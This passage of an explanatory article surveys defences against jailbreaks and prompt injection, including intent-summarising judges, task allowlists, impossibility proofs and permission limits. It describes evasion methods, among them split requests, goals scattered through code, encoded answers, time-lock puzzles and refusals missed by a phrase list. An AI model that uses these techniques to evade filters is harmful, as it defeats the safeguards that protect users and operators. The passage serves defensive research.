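| Gemini 3 Flash, with instructions | 146 (92%) | 37 (5%) | 2.02 |

The first two are small classifiers that output a label. Gemini is a general-purpose model that has to infer the user's intent before it outputs a verdict. It caught almost six times as many attacks as PromptGuard with the same number of false alarms, but took 50 times as long.

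### Stating the purpose before judging it

Reducing a sentence to a pair such as (bypass, security) is meant to capture what the user wants. A language model can work that out from a question in the passive voice or a long story without a separate rule for each.

*Intention Analysis Makes LLMs A Good Jailbreak Defender* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2024) tested an early version that uses the chatbot's own model. The model first states the essential intention of the prompt. It then receives a second instruction to answer with that intention in mind and follow safety policy. Across eight models, the average attack success rate fell from 50.6% to 2.4%. When the team instead asked the models only whether each prompt was harmful, the average fell to 20.4%. Stating the intention seems to help, although the reminder about policy may explain part of the difference.

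The extra step raised GPT-3.5's time per prompt from 6.1 to 8.3 seconds, and that of Vicuna-7B, a small open model, from 10.2 to 17.3 seconds. It also made some models less useful. On ordinary requests, a judge preferred Llama 3's answer to a reference answer 78.8% of the time without the step and 69.6% with it, while Llama 2's rate hardly changed.

In the same year, *SelfDefend* reduced the delay by running the check alongside the answer. One model answers the prompt while another examines it, and the system holds back the answer until the second model reports no violation. The researchers compared two instructions for the second model. The direct one asks it to quote the part of the prompt that breaks the rules. The intent one asks it to summarize the request first. These are the average attack success rates over ten kinds of attack:

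| Model | No extra check | Direct instruction | Intent instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 65.5% | 59.8% | 23.6% |
| GPT-4 | 31.5% | 5.0% | 9.4% |

Summarizing the intent helped the weaker model a great deal, but the stronger model did better without it. In three of the four setups, more than 95% of ordinary prompts had no extra delay. Neither instruction reliably stopped indirect attacks. An attack that splits a request into parts still succeeded 71% of the time against GPT-3.5 with the intent instruction, and one that gives only clues succeeded 26% to 28% of the time against GPT-4. For most attacks, the researchers counted any answer without a listed refusal phrase as a success, so some of the counted successes may have been useless answers.

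Le and colleagues add more steps. Their judge takes the whole conversation as input and produces a draft verdict, an argument against it, and a final verdict with a confidence level, so that operators can choose how cautious to be. Using the whole conversation should help with requests spread over several messages. The extra reasoning is less certain to help, because a similar step made another detector worse.

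### A list of permitted tasks

That detector comes from *PromptSleuth* (Wang, Zhang and Gu, 2025). The operator states what the application is for, such as managing email, instead of listing what users may not ask. A language model reduces each prompt to tasks of two to five words and compares them with the permitted task. If any task is unrelated, the system treats the prompt as an injection. "Send email" passes, but "send API token" (a token is a kind of password for programs) and "retrieve access credential" don't, because neither task is related to managing email, however it is worded.

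An operator who lists the permitted tasks doesn't have to predict how attackers will phrase their requests. This works only for an application with a narrow job. A general chatbot has too many permitted tasks to list, so its operator still has to decide what to forbid.

The results depend heavily on the model that writes the summaries:

| Test | Model | Attacks missed | Harmless prompts flagged |
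|---|---|---|---|
| PromptSleuth's own | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.09% | 14.5% |
| PromptSleuth's own | GPT-5-mini | 0.07% | 0.08% |
| AgentDojo, a test of AI agents | GPT-4.1-mini | 5.3% | 2.9% |
| AgentDojo, a test of AI agents | GPT-5-mini | 3.4% | 2.4% |

GPT-4.1-mini often mistook text inside a document for an instruction. GPT-5-mini rarely did, but its check took 13.6 seconds, compared with 1.8 for GPT-4.1-mini. Wang and colleagues recommend GPT-4.1-mini as the best compromise, which is hard to accept because its false positive rate was 14.5% on their main test. In a smaller test drawn from their benchmark, it flagged none of the 57 harmless prompts. If its true false positive rate on those prompts were 14.5%, this would happen only about once in 7,000 tries, so the smaller test was probably easier. Asking GPT-4.1-mini to explain its reasoning raised the share of attacks it missed from zero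 to 14.9% and nearly doubled the delay.

The trained detector DataSentinel also did poorly on PromptSleuth's broader benchmark, missing two-thirds of the attacks, though it had made no mistakes on the benchmark its developers built.

Short summaries lose information, as verb–object pairs do. Wang and colleagues give the example of an injection that changes a request for the cheapest hotel into one for the most expensive. Both requests are to book a hotel, so the injected task looks legitimate.

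Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DoubtProbe*, prove a general version of this point. Let f(Q) be the short form that a system extracts from a request Q. If

f(Q₁) = f(Q₂)

but the two requests differ in some important respect, nothing computed from f alone can reliably recover the difference. Yin and colleagues apply this to reconstructing requests, but it applies equally to blocking them. The pair (reset, router), for example, doesn't show whether the user wants the router reset or left alone. Adding more detail to the short form would fix this, but it would also separate more paraphrases of the same request, and the filter shortens requests precisely so that paraphrases will match.

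### When the attacker targets the summary

The model that summarizes a request to recover the user's intent also has to process the attacker's text, and role-play and nested stories already disrupt that recovery. Yin and colleagues argue that a defence based on recovering intent becomes unreliable against attacks designed to disrupt the recovery.

Their own system uses the disruption as a warning sign. It extracts the structure of a prompt, rebuilds the prompt from that structure alone and checks whether anything important has disappeared. If an attacker has scattered a goal through lines of code, the rebuilt version may lose it, and the mismatch reveals the attack. A second check looks for more openly stated goals in the original prompt. With the 72-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, the system cut the attack success rate on one jailbreak benchmark from 29.3% to 10.0%, and on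 code-based attacks from 15.2% to 0.1%. It wrongly blocked about 2% of harmless prompts. One in ten attacks on the jailbreak benchmark still succeeded, although these are much harder to stop than copies of a known prompt.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SAID*, ask the protected model to test its own summaries. The model states the user's goal in a sentence, ignoring stories and formatting tricks. For a long prompt, it does this separately for each part. The system then puts a short phrase such as "Can I" before each goal and sends it back to the model. If the model refuses any of the goals, the system refuses the whole prompt:

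refuse if Refusal(s₁) or Refusal(s₂) or … or Refusal(sₖ)

where s₁ to sₖ are the goals with the phrase added.

The average harm score of Vicuna-7B's answers fell from 4.34 to 1.05, on a scale from 1 to 5, across six kinds of attack. Three other models ended between 1.03 and 1.27. Generating each token took 4% to 34% longer. Chen and colleagues also tested Zhang's intention analysis, which matched their own method's harm scores on three of the four models but lowered the quality of Llama 2's ordinary answers from 4.06 to 2.41 out of 5. Zhang and colleagues had found almost no loss of quality on that model. The two teams used different tests, and Chen and colleagues were evaluating a rival method, so it remains unclear how much intention analysis lowers answer quality.

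SAID still contains a keyword list. To decide whether the model has refused a goal, the program searches its reply for phrases such as "I cannot" and "I'm sorry". A list is better suited to this than to checking prompts, because the attacker doesn't write the text being searched. But if the model refuses in words that aren't on the list, or with a curly apostrophe where the list has a straight one, the program continues as if the model hadn't refused, which could let an attack through.

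The tests covered only older open models, and nobody tried to design prompts to defeat the summaries. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that an adaptive attacker might try this.

### What the proofs rule out

Better summaries can't solve every case. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) gives two arguments about filters that try to judge meaning. In the first, a model writes its answer in a code that the user can reverse. The same string may decode to a soup recipe under one key and weapon instructions under another, so a filter that sees only the string can't tell which it is. The argument assumes that the model can apply the code correctly and that the filter doesn't have the key. A filter that reads the whole conversation may find the key there, but it then has to decode the answer too.

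Their second argument is about requests that a user splits into permitted parts. If each answer is acceptable alone and the user combines them elsewhere, a filter that checks each exchange separately has no basis for blocking any of them. The questions about locks, alarm sensors and security shifts are an example.

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, study filters that have less computing time than the model they protect. Their proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which take a set number of steps to solve and can't be solved faster by doing the steps in parallel. If a prompt hides a request inside such a puzzle, the model has time to find it and the filter doesn't. To any such filter, these attacks look the same as certain harmless prompts:

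|P(filter blocks an attack) − P(filter blocks a harmless prompt)| ≤ ε

where ε is too small to matter. A filter that blocked 90% of these attacks would therefore have to block about 90% of the matching harmless prompts.

The proof depends on standard but unproven assumptions in cryptography, and it shows only that some models can be attacked this way. The attack works only if the model can solve the puzzle and then acts on the result. The proof doesn't cover a checker with as much computing time as the model, which is one argument for using a large model as the judge. It does cover blocklists, which do almost no computing, though they can also be defeated without cryptography.

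These results rule out a filter that stops every attack without blocking honest people. They don't predict how many attacks a filter will stop in practice, since that depends on who is attacking and how hard they try.

### Filters or permissions

Defenders of lists make two practical claims. The first is that a list takes little compute and can reduce the work of a slower detector behind it. In the earlier example, the list matched 10,490 requests in a million. If the operator refuses those and sends everything else to a model, the list saves only about 1% of the model's work. If the operator sends only the matches to the model, the list saves 99% of the work, but the model never checks the half of disallowed requests that the list misses. Refusing matches outright would save more during a flood of identical attacks, when a list could stop a large share of the traffic.

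When a jailbreak spreads on a forum, an operator can add its text to a blocklist within minutes, which is faster than training a new detector. The regular expressions in *Rapid Response* were weaker against altered attacks, but most people who try a jailbreak from a forum will paste it unchanged.

Other researchers think this approach relies too much on reading text. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences, including trained detectors, with methods that adapted to each one. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original papers had reported success rates near zero for most of them. Maiorano needed far less effort to defeat a short list with paraphrases.

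*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (UK National Cyber Security Centre, 2025) explains why this is hard to fix. SQL injection is an older attack in which someone types database commands into a form. Programmers can prevent it by marking the user's input as data, which the database never runs. A language model has no such boundary, because instructions and data reach it as the same stream of text. The Centre therefore advises developers to assume some injections will succeed and to use ordinary code to limit what the system can do.

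If an assistant can read and send email, someone who keeps sending it different injections will probably get one past the filter eventually. But if the assistant needs its user's approval to send anything to a new address, that injection can't send the user's files to a stranger unless the user approves, however the attacker words it. However, people who must approve every email may stop reading what they approve.

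Permissions can also separate requests that look the same in a summary. An assistant with a limit of £120 a night won't book the most expensive hotel, even though a filter classifies that booking and a cheaper one as the same task.

But limiting a model's permissions does little when the answer itself causes the harm. A chatbot can explain how to bypass a router's security without having access to any router. The operator can restrict who may ask, as with the administrator whose employer has registered her account, but must still decide whether the model should answer everyone else. The case for limiting permissions is therefore strongest for agents that act on untrusted text, while chatbots that only write have the most need of filters. OWASP's guidance recommends both, which makes sense for the many products that write answers and also act on untrusted text.

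### Where lists remain

AWS and Microsoft still offer lists for customers' own terms, as described earlier, and official guidance in China includes them. The national cybersecurity standards committee's *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service* (2024) calls for a library of at least 10,000 keywords covering 17 kinds of risk. It recommends at least 200 keywords for each risk involving political and other prohibited content, at least 100 for each risk involving discrimination, and updates at least once a week. A national standard on the same subject took effect in November 2025.

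Providers can use keywords to clean training data and, along with trained classifiers, to check what users type. The 2024 document also sets error limits: a service should refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of a set it ought to answer. The second limit gives providers a reason not to block every question containing a listed word, but it is still loose, since a service could refuse one acceptable question in 20.

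Patterns also remain useful for text with a fixed form. Besides their classifier, Rao and colleagues built a scanner that uses regular expressions to look for system commands, hidden characters and links to remote images, which can leak information when a program displays them. Links are easier to match than requests for a secret, which users can word in many ways, because a link must follow a certain syntax to work. The team reports no separate results for this scanner, so its error rates are unknown.

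Some researchers now have a model write the rules and decide when to apply them. Hu and Hooi (2026), in *A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*, start with an empty memory. After each answer, a model scores the harm from 1 to 10. If the score is 7 or more, the attack has succeeded, and a model writes a rule describing how the prompt disguised its request:

If the request uses [this disguise], then [refuse in this way].

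Each rule leaves out the topic, so a rule drawn from a role-play about drugs can also apply to a role-play about weapons. The system stores at most four rules for each kind of disguise, which should keep the memory short enough for a person to read.

Like the patterns in *Rapid Response*, these rules come too late to stop the first attack of a new kind. They also depend on a classifier that, before the model answers, either labels the disguise in the prompt or labels the prompt harmless. If it labels an attack harmless, the system applies no rules to it and writes no new one, even when the answer is later judged harmful. An attacker who finds a disguise that the classifier consistently misses could keep using it.

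Each request also needs at least three model calls, so the method is slower than a blocklist. To choose a rule, the system first compares labels. If none match, a model looks for relevant rules. If that fails too, the system counts the keywords that the prompt shares with each rule.
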